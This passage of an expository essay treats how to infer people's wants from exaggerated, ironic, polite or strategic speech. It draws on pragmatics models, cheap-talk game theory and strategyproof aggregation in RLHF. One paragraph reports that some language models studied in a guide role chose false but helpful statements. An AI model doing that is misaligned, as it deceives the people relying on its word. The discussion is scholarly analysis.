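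|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | Yes | "Ja" | Yes | Truthfully yes: "ja" |
| Yes | True | No | "Da" | No | Truthfully no: "ja" |
| Yes | False | Yes | "Da" | No | Falsely yes: "ja" |
| Yes | False | No | "Ja" | Yes | Falsely no: "ja" |
| No | True | Yes | "Da" | No | Truthfully no: "da" |
| No | True | No | "Ja" | Yes | Truthfully yes: "da" |
| No | False | Yes | "Ja" | Yes | Falsely no: "da" |
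| No | False | No | "Da" | No | Falsely yes: "da" |

The god says "ja" in all four cases where the correct answer to Q is yes, and "da" in all four where it is no.

The signs that described Ana's remarks about tea explain why. Let q be +1 if the correct answer to Q is yes and −1 if it is no. Let h be +1 for an honest god and −1 for a liar, and let w be +1 if "ja" means yes and −1 if it means no. The god answers Q itself with "ja" when q·h·w = +1. The longer question asks whether that product is +1, and he applies his honesty and his vocabulary again when he answers it. He therefore says "ja" when

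(q·h·w)·h·w = q·h²·w² = q = +1.

The square of −1 is 1, so both unknowns disappear. *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form* (Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga, 2018) discusses why the meaning of "da" and "ja" is irrelevant to solving the puzzle. Rabern and Rabern note that the gods could even have separate private languages, as long as each uses the two words for yes and no.

To deal with Random, the solver first asks god B the longer question with "Is A Random?" as Q. If he says "ja", either A or B is Random, so C is not. If he says "da", A is not Random. Either answer identifies a god who is True or False. The solver then asks that god, in the same form, whether he is True and whether B is Random. From his answers the solver can work out which god is which, and so who lies, without learning which word means yes.

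Rabern and Rabern found that even Random is predictable under Boolos's exact rules, because Random's coin decides whether he speaks truly or falsely, not which word he utters. If you add "in your current mental state" to the longer question, he answers it as a consistent truth-teller or a consistent liar, and either way his answer is correct. The method therefore works even if a speaker switches between honesty and lying from one question to the next, provided that he doesn't switch partway through one. Rabern and Rabern also proposed a harder version of the puzzle in which the coin chooses the word directly.

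Other requirements are harder to meet outside the puzzle. If a god has a false belief about Q, that belief enters the product only once, so the longer question reveals what he believes rather than what is true. The same applies if he misunderstands Q. He must also be able to predict his own answers, and the question must have an answer he can give. Rabern and Rabern point out that some don't, such as "Are you going to answer 'ja' to this question?" If "ja" means no, True can't answer it truthfully, and they suppose that his head explodes.

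Above all, the liar has to lie about what he would say as well as about Q. A person who fits the inverted reading lies only about her wants. Suppose Ana prefers coffee but always claims to prefer tea, and someone asks her, "If I asked you whether you prefer tea, would you say yes?" This question is about her speech, so she truthfully says yes. An honest woman who prefers tea would give the same answer, because h enters the product only once and is not cancelled.

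False also can hardly expect to deceive anyone who knows his rule, because they can use it to get the truth from him. A person who wants to deceive chooses whichever answer supports their story. If the waiter asks Ben whether he would say yes to a decaf, Ben will truthfully say yes.

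## Exaggeration, irony and politeness

A mother who tells her son "I've told you a million times" knows the number is false, so she hasn't made a mistake. On the traditional definition she isn't lying either, because she doesn't want him to believe the number, whereas Ben's lie works only if the waiter believes it. She expects her son to understand that she has told him often and is tired of it.

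Irony also depends on the listener recognizing that the speaker doesn't mean the words literally. *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* gives the example of someone who says "It's great weather for our picnic today" when it has rained all day. Politeness is less clear-cut. A dinner guest who calls the soup lovely may expect the host to know that guests always praise the soup, or may be telling a white lie and hoping the host believes it.

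Exaggeration, irony and politeness mislead a literal-minded observer differently. A man who says he is dying for a coffee does want one, but less strongly than his words suggest. An ironic remark, taken literally, suggests the opposite of what the speaker wants. If a polite guest would have praised any soup, the host can't tell from his praise whether he liked this one.

The same exaggerated words can be cooperative or manipulative. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* (Krieger, 2023) distinguishes honest hyperbole, which uses a falsehood to make the truth clearer, from dishonest hyperbole, which the speaker wants the listener to take as accurate. A child who says "I am so very hungry" to get a bigger helping is exaggerating dishonestly. The mother who says "a million times" is exaggerating honestly, and psychologists' best models are of honest speakers.

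### Working back from words to purposes

The rational speech act framework describes conversation as a chain of people reasoning about one another. It has three steps:

1. A *literal listener* knows what words mean and what the world is usually like, and takes every statement at face value.
2. A *speaker* chooses words according to how well they would get her point across to the literal listener.
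3. A *pragmatic listener* hears the words and reasons back to what the speaker must have had in mind.

In the simplest version the speaker's only purpose is to convey the facts. She would then never exaggerate, because someone who wants a friend to know that her kettle cost 50 dollars has no reason to say 10,000. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, made two changes. They added the speaker's attitude to what she might convey, and they allowed her to care about conveying the attitude without caring whether the listener gets the price right. The pragmatic listener now has to infer the price s, the attitude a and the purpose g from the utterance u:

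L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ P(s) · P(a | s) · P(g) · S₁(u | s, a, g), where the sum is over all purposes g.

Here P(s) is how common each price is, P(a | s) is how likely each attitude is at that price, P(g) is how common each purpose is, and S₁ is the probability that such a speaker would choose those words.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose kettles cost either 50 or 10,000 dollars, and one buyer in a thousand pays 10,000. All of those buyers feel overcharged, and so do a quarter of the buyers who pay 50. Half of all buyers want to tell a friend the price, and the other half want to convey only how they feel about it. They can say only "50 dollars" or "10,000 dollars".

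A literal listener who hears "10,000 dollars" is certain that the buyer feels overcharged. One who hears "50 dollars" thinks there is a 25 per cent chance. In the model, speakers choose each phrase in proportion to how strongly it would convince the literal listener of their point. A buyer who wants to convey that she feels overcharged therefore says "10,000 dollars" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent, whatever she paid. A contented buyer who wants to convey her contentment never says it. Among a million buyers:

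| Price paid | Feeling | What the buyer wants to convey | Buyers | Buyers who say "10,000 dollars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Overcharged | The price | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | Overcharged | The feeling | 500 | 400 |
| 50 | Either | The price | 499,500 | 0 |
| 50 | Overcharged | The feeling | 124,875 | 99,900 |
| 50 | Content | The feeling | 374,625 | 0 |

Of the 100,800 buyers who say "10,000 dollars", only 900 (less than 1%) paid that much, but all 100,800 feel overcharged. The pragmatic listener can therefore conclude that the sentence is almost certainly false and that the speaker feels overcharged.

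Kao and colleagues tested a fuller version with ten prices, from 50 to 10,001 dollars, for electric kettles, watches and laptops. They asked 30 people how likely each price was for each item, and 30 people how likely a buyer at each price was to find it expensive, and put the answers into the model. Another 120 people read short scenes in which someone tells a friend what an item cost, and judged what the speaker had really paid. The less plausible the stated price was for the item, the more readily people treated it as an exaggeration. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.97, but the researchers had fitted two of the model's parameters to them.

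In a second experiment, 160 people learned both what the buyer had paid and what he said he had paid, and judged whether he thought the item was too expensive. At any given price, they were more confident that he thought so when he had exaggerated. The model did less well here, with a correlation of 0.78, though people's answers were also noisier.

These are strong results about how listeners interpret exaggeration, but they can't show that listeners interpret it correctly, because the buyers were fictional and had no actual feelings to compare with the interpretations. Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* that the language models they tested interpreted numbers strikingly differently from people.

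### When the background knowledge is about values

The listener in the kettle example relies heavily on knowing what kettles usually cost. If half of all kettles cost 10,000 dollars, 90 per cent of the buyers who named that price would have paid it, and the listener should usually believe them. Similarly, when Kao and colleagues made every price equally likely in their model, it no longer distinguished between kettles, watches and laptops as people did.

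We can recognize an exaggerated price for a kettle by looking up what kettles cost, without knowing what the buyer wants. Recognizing irony about wants is harder because we must already know something about what people want. For example, when someone says "great weather for a picnic" in the rain, we hear it as irony because we know that people don't like picnicking in the rain.

Suppose that one employee in a hundred enjoys long meetings and sincerely says "Great, another meeting", while ten of the other 99 say it ironically. A colleague who reads the remark in an email should guess that it is ironic, and he will be right about ten of the eleven people who say it. He will be wrong about the one with unusual values, concluding that she dislikes long meetings when she enjoys them. He can do better if he can hear her voice or knows her well, but a system that learns what people want from written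 records will often have neither advantage.

### How was my poem?

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) proposed that polite speakers want three things at once: to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across well themselves. In their model, a speaker gives each goal a weight and chooses words that serve the weighted goals well overall.

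In one scene from the experiment, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poetry, how it was. Each of the 202 participants saw Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and learned whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. They chose what she would say from eight options: the poem was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing. Each participant judged 12 scenes, one for each combination of opinion and goal. A separate group of 51 people had judged the literal meaning of each phrase.

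When Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about a bad poem, participants tended to choose phrases like "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97 per cent of the variance in their choices. A version in which Ann cares only about informing Bob and how she comes across, not about his feelings, explained 96 per cent.

The two models fit the data nearly equally well but describe Ann quite differently. When she has been told to be both kind and informative, the full model puts 36 per cent of the weight on informing Bob, while the version without kindness puts 64 per cent on it. Yoon and colleagues had anticipated this problem and preregistered a stricter comparison that penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything. On that measure, the full model was at least 50,000 times better than the next best. The data therefore distinguished the two models, but the researchers already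 knew Ann's opinion and had told the participants her goal.

Bob knows neither, and has to work backwards. Suppose he considers all four ratings equally likely. Suppose also that a fraction k of speakers are purely kind and call every poem amazing, while the rest use the word only for poems that deserve three hearts. If Ann says "amazing", the probability that the poem deserves three hearts is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 3k/4) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3k).

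If half of all speakers are purely kind, this comes to 40 per cent, up from 25 per cent before she spoke. He would have learned far more from "terrible", because a purely kind speaker never says it. This is one reason to take complaints more seriously than compliments when learning what people like, at least where they have nothing to gain by complaining.

### Removing the restrictions

Both models make inference possible by fixing many assumptions in advance. In the kettle study, "1,000 dollars" literally means 1,000 dollars, the buyer has one of a handful of purposes, and everyone knows roughly what kettles cost. The researchers fix the meanings and allow only a narrow family of speaking rules.

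Adding just one more purpose undoes the inference about feelings. Suppose the listener thinks that some buyers want to convey the *opposite* of what they feel, and that they are as common as buyers who want to convey their feelings truthfully. A contented buyer with this purpose says "10,000 dollars" 80 per cent of the time, as does a sincere buyer who feels overcharged. If we ignore the few buyers who really paid that much, the remark is now equally likely under either feeling, so the chance that the buyer feels overcharged stays at one in four, as it was before she spoke. More remarks from the same buyer wouldn't help, as with the symmetric prior in Ana's case.

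Letting the meanings of words vary causes a different problem. Suppose that every professor in a field writes "outstanding" about every student who is at least competent, and every admissions committee understands this. We can describe what the professors are doing in two ways.

| | Everyone exaggerates | The word has changed |
|---|---|---|
| What "outstanding" means in a letter | Exceptional | Competent |
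| What the professor believes | The student is competent | The student is competent |
| How the professor writes | Overstates, and expects the committee to discount it | Says what he thinks |
| What the committee concludes | The student is competent | The student is competent |

Both descriptions predict the same letters and the same admissions. A third possibility, that the students really are all exceptional, is easier to rule out because someone can examine the students, but examining them would not show whether the word has changed meaning.

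Speaks's version of Lewis's account, which bases meaning on what people believe when they say or hear a sentence, suggests that "outstanding" now means "competent". But by the same test, "I've told you a million times" would just mean "I've told you often" and wouldn't be an exaggeration. One might reply that "outstanding" still means "exceptional" in restaurant reviews, so we should keep one meaning and add a rule that professors overstate. That removes a dictionary entry but adds a rule, and it isn't obvious which is simpler.

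History may not settle it either, because words can gradually shift from one description to the other. Krieger simulated populations in which speakers want a stronger response than listeners want to give. Each population starts with three words for three levels of intensity. Speakers begin to use the strong words for milder cases, and listeners then interpret those words more weakly. Fewer words remain in use as the two sides' interests move further apart, and usually only one remains when their interests differ most.

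English words for "very" seem to behave like this. Krieger traces the earliest recorded one, "swithe", from an adjective meaning "strong" to its peak in early Middle English and its later disappearance. A collection of British football reporting over twenty years shows players giving 110 per cent, then 120, then 130, then 140. Krieger can measure how far the simulated words drift because each simulation begins with known meanings, whereas an observer who arrived halfway through would see only the current usage.

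### The newcomer's letter

The choice between the two descriptions matters when someone doesn't follow the local custom. Suppose a professor arrives from a country where "outstanding" still describes one student in fifty, and she uses it for a student who deserves it. The committee takes the word to mean "competent" and admits someone else. When she accurately describes her next student as "good", the committee suspects that something is wrong with him.

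A system that had learned that "outstanding" means "competent" would make the same mistakes. If it had kept the old meaning and learned separately that local professors exaggerate, it could at least check whether this professor does. The difference also affects how to read the rest of a local professor's letter. If he exaggerates, the committee should be wary when he adds that she is the best student he has taught in ten years. They have no such reason to doubt him if he was only using "outstanding" in its new sense.

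The committee could telephone him and ask whether she is really outstanding. Someone who had exaggerated might admit that she is fine but not outstanding, whereas someone using the word in its new sense would say yes and be puzzled by the question. This helps if the committee can assume that he exaggerates less on the telephone than on paper.

People exaggerate how much they want things. In some circles, everyone says they "would love to" come to every event. An assistant filling the last seat at a dinner may therefore choose a regular who said "I'd love to" but barely cares over a newcomer who said "I'd like to" and had been looking forward to it all week.

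### Guides who could have exaggerated

Exaggeration can also help the person who hears it. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a guide who advises mushroom pickers and cares only about how well they do. The guide often gave direct instructions or exaggerated the value of a feature when she was thinking mainly about the current patch, but she preferred true descriptions that would be useful anywhere when she was thinking about many future patches.

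In this world a mushroom's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its texture. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2; spots are worth 1, a plain surface 0 and stripes −1. Imagine a patch with a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain blue one worth −2 and a striped blue one worth −3. The pickers believe what they hear but choose somewhat erratically. Using the model's settings, we can work out what happens when the guide describes the spots:

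| What the guide says | Chance of picking the spotted mushroom | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| "Spotted is +1" (true) | 91% | 0.68 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 99.5% | 0.98 |

The false statement makes the pickers more confident in the right choice, so a guide who cares only about results will prefer it.

The simulation left open whether people would do this. Later in 2022, the group reported an experiment in which people played the guide (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022, *How to talk so AI will learn*). The group recruited 119 people online and kept 99, who each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 pieces of advice. For each tourist, participants chose what seemed most helpful to say from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, some of them exaggerated. They chose descriptions 1,569 times, and these were almost always true, even when an exaggeration would have earned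 the tourist more.

This mattered for learning the guides' reward function. A listener who reasoned about the guide's purposes did better overall than one who took the words literally, with an average reward of 0.94 against 0.79 in future patches. But all of the gain came from instructions. On descriptions, this listener did slightly worse than the literal one, by about 0.07. When a guide said that spots were worth 1, the listener would have done better to believe her, but it considered 2 a serious possibility because a guide who cared only about results might have said anything useful.

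The result is encouraging for learning from what people say, but it doesn't show that people prefer truth to helpfulness. Participants never saw how the tourists responded, so some may not have realised that exaggerating would help. The researchers also excluded anyone who chose the true value on fewer than seven of eight test questions. Those questions offered only −1 and +1, so they caught people who had the sign wrong, but they may also have suggested that the researchers wanted true answers. The guides also gained nothing if a tourist picked badly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone.

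As in the other models, Sumers and colleagues fixed much in advance. They assumed that the guide and the tourists both knew what the words meant. They also fixed how sharply tourists respond to advice, because they could not have reliably estimated both this and the guide's own consistency.

Later work adds truthfulness to the guide's aims. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, describe a speaker who cares about both what the listener believes and what the listener does. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use a simple version of this idea to study language models in the guide's role:

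U = λ · (value of the listener's choice) + (1 − λ) · (1 if the statement is true, −1 if it is false).

Prompting the models to reason before answering made them more helpful but often less truthful. Some models chose false statements that would help the tourist, which the human guides had mostly avoided.

In the patch above, exaggerating raises the value of the tourist's choice by 0.30 and lowers the honesty score by 2. A guide who always picks the better of the two statements will therefore exaggerate only if λ is above about 0.87. If she says spots are worth 1, the tourist can rule out the highest values of λ, but he still can't tell whether she cares mostly about the truth or about him.

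## Speech aimed at changing what the listener does

The simulated guide said spots were worth 2 because she knew the mushroom pickers would believe her. If they had halved every number they heard, she would have had to say 4 to get the same result.

*Strategic speech* is speech chosen for its effect on what the listener does. It can be false, like Ben's order for decaf, or true. A patient who mentions her chest pain before her sore throat to get an appointment today is speaking both strategically and honestly. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) notes that lying depends on the accepted meaning of a message, and deception on how the audience interprets it.

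A strategic speaker chooses words according to how the listener will act on them, so the speaking rule g(m, b, v) becomes g(m, b, v, L), where L is the listener's rule for turning words into actions. This means that a new method of learning from speech can change the speech it learns from. If a system starts to discount complaints because people complain too much, for example, those who notice will complain more. Slips and malapropisms don't create this difficulty, because someone who says "decaf" by accident will keep doing so however the waiter allows for it.

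### A patient and her doctor

Economists study this problem with models of *cheap talk*, in which a speaker whose interests may differ from the listener's sends messages that the listener can't verify and that don't directly affect either one's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model.

Suppose that Nora's pain, t, lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only she knows it. Her doctor hears what she says and chooses a dose, a. He wants the dose to match her pain, and she wants it to be 0.1 higher. Their losses are

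(a − t)² for the doctor and (a − t − 0.1)² for Nora.

Both know all this, including the 0.1. An *equilibrium* is a way of speaking and a way of responding such that neither person would gain by changing only their own part.

Telling the exact truth is not an equilibrium, because if the doctor believed every number, Nora would add 0.1, and if he then subtracted 0.1, she would add 0.2. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why she may still be able to tell him something. If she can use only vaguer terms, even the smallest exaggeration may be too large to benefit her.

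Suppose she has two words, and says "severe" if her pain is above some cutoff c and "mild" if it is below. The doctor's best response to each word is the average pain of the patients who use it, which is c/2 for "mild" and (1 + c)/2 for "severe". A patient exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two doses, so the dose she wants must lie halfway between them:

c + 0.1 = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2].

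This gives c = 0.3, and doses of 0.15 and 0.65.

| Nora's pain | Dose she wants | Distance from 0.15 | Distance from 0.65 | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | "Mild" |
| 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 | "Mild" |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.24 | "Severe" |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | "Severe" |

A third word would not help. In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each word must cover a wider range of pain than the word below it, by four times the difference between what the speaker and listener want. Here each range must be 0.4 wider than the last, so three words would cover ranges of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. In general, if the speaker wants an action d higher than the listener does, N words can be informative only if 2dN(N − 1) is less than 1.

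| Difference d | Most words that can carry information |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | None: the listener learns nothing |

Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected one.

Nora's freedom to exaggerate harms her as well as the doctor, as the average losses show:

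| Arrangement | Doctor's average loss | Nora's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor ignores her | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| She uses two words | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Something forces her to tell the exact truth | 0 | 0.010 |
| She chooses the dose herself | 0.010 | 0 |

The doctor would do better to let Nora choose the dose than to interpret what she says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites Wouter Dessein's result that, in this model, the listener does better by handing over the decision whenever cheap talk could convey any information. But the comparison assumes that Nora knows what each dose will do, so a patient who thinks antibiotics cure colds should not choose her own treatment.

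### Swapping the words

Suppose that patients say "mild" when their pain is above 0.3 and "severe" when it is below, and that doctors understand this. Nobody would gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium too, and each patient gets the same dose as before. Incentives determine how much the words convey but not which word conveys what. Farrell and Rabin give a similar example, in which a job applicant says that her ability is low when it is high, and the firm gives her the demanding job. They compare this to the experience of Americans in Greece, where the word for "yes" is "ne".

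There is also always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores her. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when two people share a language and want the same thing, but the definition of equilibrium allows it.

They call the swap "inessential", because the applicant gets the right job either way. It matters more to an observer who has only the words. Suppose a researcher reads a thousand patients' records, and 700 contain the word "severe". If pain is evenly spread between 0 and 1, this fits patients who use the words normally and want a dose 0.1 higher than their doctors do. It fits equally well if the patients have swapped the words and want a dose 0.1 lower, because their cutoff would be 0.7 and the 70 per cent below it would say "severe".

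The two explanations imply average pain of 0.65 and 0.35 for the people who say "severe". They assign opposite meanings to the words and opposite wants to the patients, and these reversals cancel, so both explanations fit the record equally well, as with Ana's tea. The doctors' prescriptions would show which explanation is right, because in an equilibrium the doctors know what the words mean. A system that has replaced the doctor can't learn what its patients mean from its own prescriptions.

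### Words that already have a meaning

Real patients and doctors already share a language before the appointment. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell (1993) assumed that listeners understand even an unexpected message and only have to decide whether to believe it. Roughly, they should believe a new message if exactly the people it describes would gain from being believed. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no new message would pass this test.

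Nora's two-word equilibrium fails it. Suppose she says, "This is worse than severe; my pain is above 0.63." If the doctor believes her, he will give the average for that range, about 0.82. Only patients whose pain is above 0.63 prefer that to the 0.65 they would get for saying "severe", so the message is credible. But once patients talk this way, only those between 0.3 and 0.63 say "severe", and the doctor lowers their dose to 0.47. A patient at 0.6 will then claim to be above 0.63, so the message is no longer credible.

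The survey *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty* reports that Farrell showed no equilibrium in this model is neologism-proof, so his test is too strict to predict what people will say here. His assumption that people share a common language is more useful for interpreting speech, because it removes the puzzle about swapped words. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb makes this assumption directly by requiring information to pass through the literal meaning of the message, which rules out equilibria where people use words in unusual senses. Both Farrell and Streb assume what messages mean rather than deriving it from the incentives.

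Experiments suggest that a shared language affects how people play these games. In *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheaptalk games*, Lai and Lim (2018) found that when messages had literal meanings, the credibility of a new message predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium, and receivers seemed to understand why. But people need to know they share the language. In *Fragile meaning* (2024), players agreed about the best action in every situation, but weren't sure whether messages with obvious meanings were available to the sender. Their behaviour better fitted equilibria in which receivers ignore the messages.

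### When lying is costly

Talk is rarely completely free. Kartik lists several reasons why misreporting might cost the speaker something: someone may check and punish her, faking evidence takes effort, and many people dislike lying. He adds a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model that grows with the distance between what the speaker claims and the truth. In Nora's case, if she claims a pain of r, her loss becomes

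(a − t − 0.1)² + k(r − t)²,

where k measures how much lying costs her.

One might expect this to make her honest. Instead, Kartik finds that almost everyone exaggerates and the listener corrects for it. With k = 0.5, his equations give these results:

| Nora's pain | What she claims | What the doctor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
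| 0.9 | 1.00 | Between 0.76 and 1 |

When pain is below 0.76, every patient exaggerates, but the doctor can still work out the exact level. Above 0.76, patients run out of room to exaggerate, so they all claim the maximum. If Nora's pain is 0.5 and she honestly says so, the doctor will assume she is exaggerating and conclude that it is 0.32.

The doctor learns far more than he did from cheap talk, from which he could learn only whether Nora's pain was above 0.3. Penalties for lying can also make communication possible where cheap talk conveys nothing. In this version of the model, the speaker reveals some information as long as d is less than k + ¼.

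Speakers' reluctance to lie also helps determine what the words mean, because how much a speaker minds making a claim depends on its literal meaning. But the doctor can correct Nora's claim only if he knows both how much extra she wants and how much she minds lying. If he made the same correction for an honest patient who wanted exactly what he wanted, he would undertreat her. The model also assumes that the truth is the easiest thing to say, but honesty is harder for a teenager whose friends would laugh at him for admitting that he likes school.

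### Three people and a thermostat

When a system serves several people, each may have a reason to pull the result towards what they want. Suppose Ada, Bo and Carl share an office. Ada wants it at 18 degrees, Bo at 20 and Carl at 25. Each enters a number into the thermostat, which sets the room to the mean. Honest answers give 21 degrees, but Carl can get his 25 by entering 37, because the mean of 18, 20 and 37 is 25.

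Ada could bring the room back down to 18 by reporting −3. Suppose the thermostat therefore accepts only numbers from 10 to 30. Ada then reports 10, Bo reports 20 and Carl reports 30, which leaves the room at 20 degrees. None of them can do better by changing only their own report. A system that took these reports literally would conclude that Ada wants to work at 10 degrees.

Suppose the thermostat uses the median instead, which is the middle of the three numbers. If Ada and Bo report honestly, Carl's options look like this:

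| Carl's report | Room temperature with the mean | Room temperature with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 46 | 20 |
| 19 | 19 | 19 |

Carl can change the median only by reporting less than 20, which makes the room colder. Ada can only make it warmer, and Bo already has what he wants. Economists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

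This works only if each person has one ideal temperature and prefers settings closer to it. If Carl knows that the boss sends everyone home at 18 degrees, he may prefer 18 to 20 and report 18 to get it. Each person must also submit only one report, since Carl could otherwise move the median to 25 by opening two more accounts. The median also ignores how much each person cares. If Ada and Bo barely notice the temperature and Carl has poor circulation, 20 degrees may be a bad choice. He can't fix this by saying that it matters more to him, because the others could say the same.

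The thermostat must also interpret the reports correctly. If Carl wants a warmer room but thinks that higher numbers mean stronger cooling, he will ask for a low number and get a colder room. Once he notices the mistake, he has an incentive to learn the thermostat's scale. But this assumes that Carl acts to get what he wants. His reports also fit an inverted reading, on which he wants a cold room and keeps asking for heat. Using the median instead of the mean removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't show that people pursue their own interests.

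Even if Carl does pursue them, taking the median only ensures that an honest report is at least as good for him as any other. As long as Ada and Bo report honestly, he gets the same result whether he reports 21, 25 or 37. His report of 25 would therefore show only that he doesn't want the room colder than 20, unless we also assume that people tell the truth when lying gains them nothing.

### Labellers with a stake in the result

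Reinforcement learning from human feedback often combines the choices of many people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the usual method can have the same weakness as the mean, which is that people can gain influence by overstating how strongly they feel. When people choose somewhat randomly, how often they pick an option indicates how strongly they prefer it. The system's overall effect is then a weighted average of the effects each person's reports would have had alone.

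Suppose three labellers compare short answers with long ones many times. One mildly prefers short answers and honestly picks them 60 per cent of the time. The other two each pick them 35 per cent of the time. On average, they pick short answers 43 per cent of the time, so the system learns to give long ones. If the first labeller exaggerates the strength of her real preference by picking the short answer every time, the average rises to 57 per cent and the system learns to give short answers.

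*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses another way to manipulate the result. When the data leaves out some of what influences people's judgements, standard training implicitly combines their preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it, so a labeller can help her favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

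Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. They proved that, under one of these methods, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the resulting system almost worthless to the group by overstating her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

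Preventing all such manipulation is expensive. They also proved that with k labellers, a fully strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. For ten labellers, that is a tenth. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must do one of two things:

- It always follows the same labeller, who may disagree with everybody else.
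- It always chooses between the same two options, both of which may be useless.

This limit describes the worst case and not the usual loss. The thermostat avoids it because temperatures lie on a line and everyone prefers settings closer to their ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to systems with many features. Their method works in three steps:

1. It estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much she values each feature, and how uncertain that estimate is.
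2. It takes the median across labellers for each feature separately.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic medians that the uncertainty allows.

This works only if the system can adjust each feature independently. It could probably make its answers more formal without lengthening them, but more thorough answers might have to be longer. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a labeller could gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, provided they cover the system's possible behaviours well enough. The guarantee about the quality of the result also requires each person to make more comparisons as the group grows.

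The guarantees assume, as such methods generally do, that an honest labeller usually picks the option she values more. They also assume that a strategic labeller misreports only by choosing as though she had different values.

Another approach is to pay people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers immediately. In the simplest kind, two people earn money when their answers agree. If each expects the other to be honest, each has a reason to be honest too. But they would earn just as much if both reversed every answer, so the swapped language from the doctor's office is possible here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because payments are often impractical.

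### Listeners who train their music player

These results show that people could gain by adapting their feedback, but not whether they do. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song.

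At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new. The player in fact played songs at random in all these sessions, so differences in the songs couldn't explain differences between the groups.

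People who thought likes and dislikes counted most rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time counted most. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

Some participants may have pressed the buttons because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Cen and colleagues reply that people who heard about listening time gave 3.0 fewer ratings than those who heard nothing new, although neither group's instructions mentioned ratings. This is good evidence that people had their own ideas about how such algorithms work. The evidence that they adjusted their listening time to influence the algorithm is weaker, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also expected the instructions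 to matter more to people who were going to get recommendations, but found no clear sign of this.

The extra ratings may have been honest. People who think the algorithm uses their ratings may simply take more trouble to express their opinions, and the experiment had no independent measure of which songs they liked. In a survey afterwards, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. ChatGPT classified about 47 per cent of the answers as clearly describing strategic behaviour, but this figure is rough because it averages ten runs whose results varied widely.

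Some respondents said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones, and one gave misleading likes and dislikes on YouTube to stay unpredictable. Cen and colleagues warn that a platform could misread such behaviour when it tests a new algorithm. If people click "like" more often, they may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be trying to steer the algorithm elsewhere.

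One participant hated the Blink-182 song that the music player offered but gave it a thumbs up, hoping to hear more punk. The rating misreported the participant's opinion of the song, but a system that treated it as accurate and played similar bands would have done what the participant wanted.

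## What studies of honesty and error can establish

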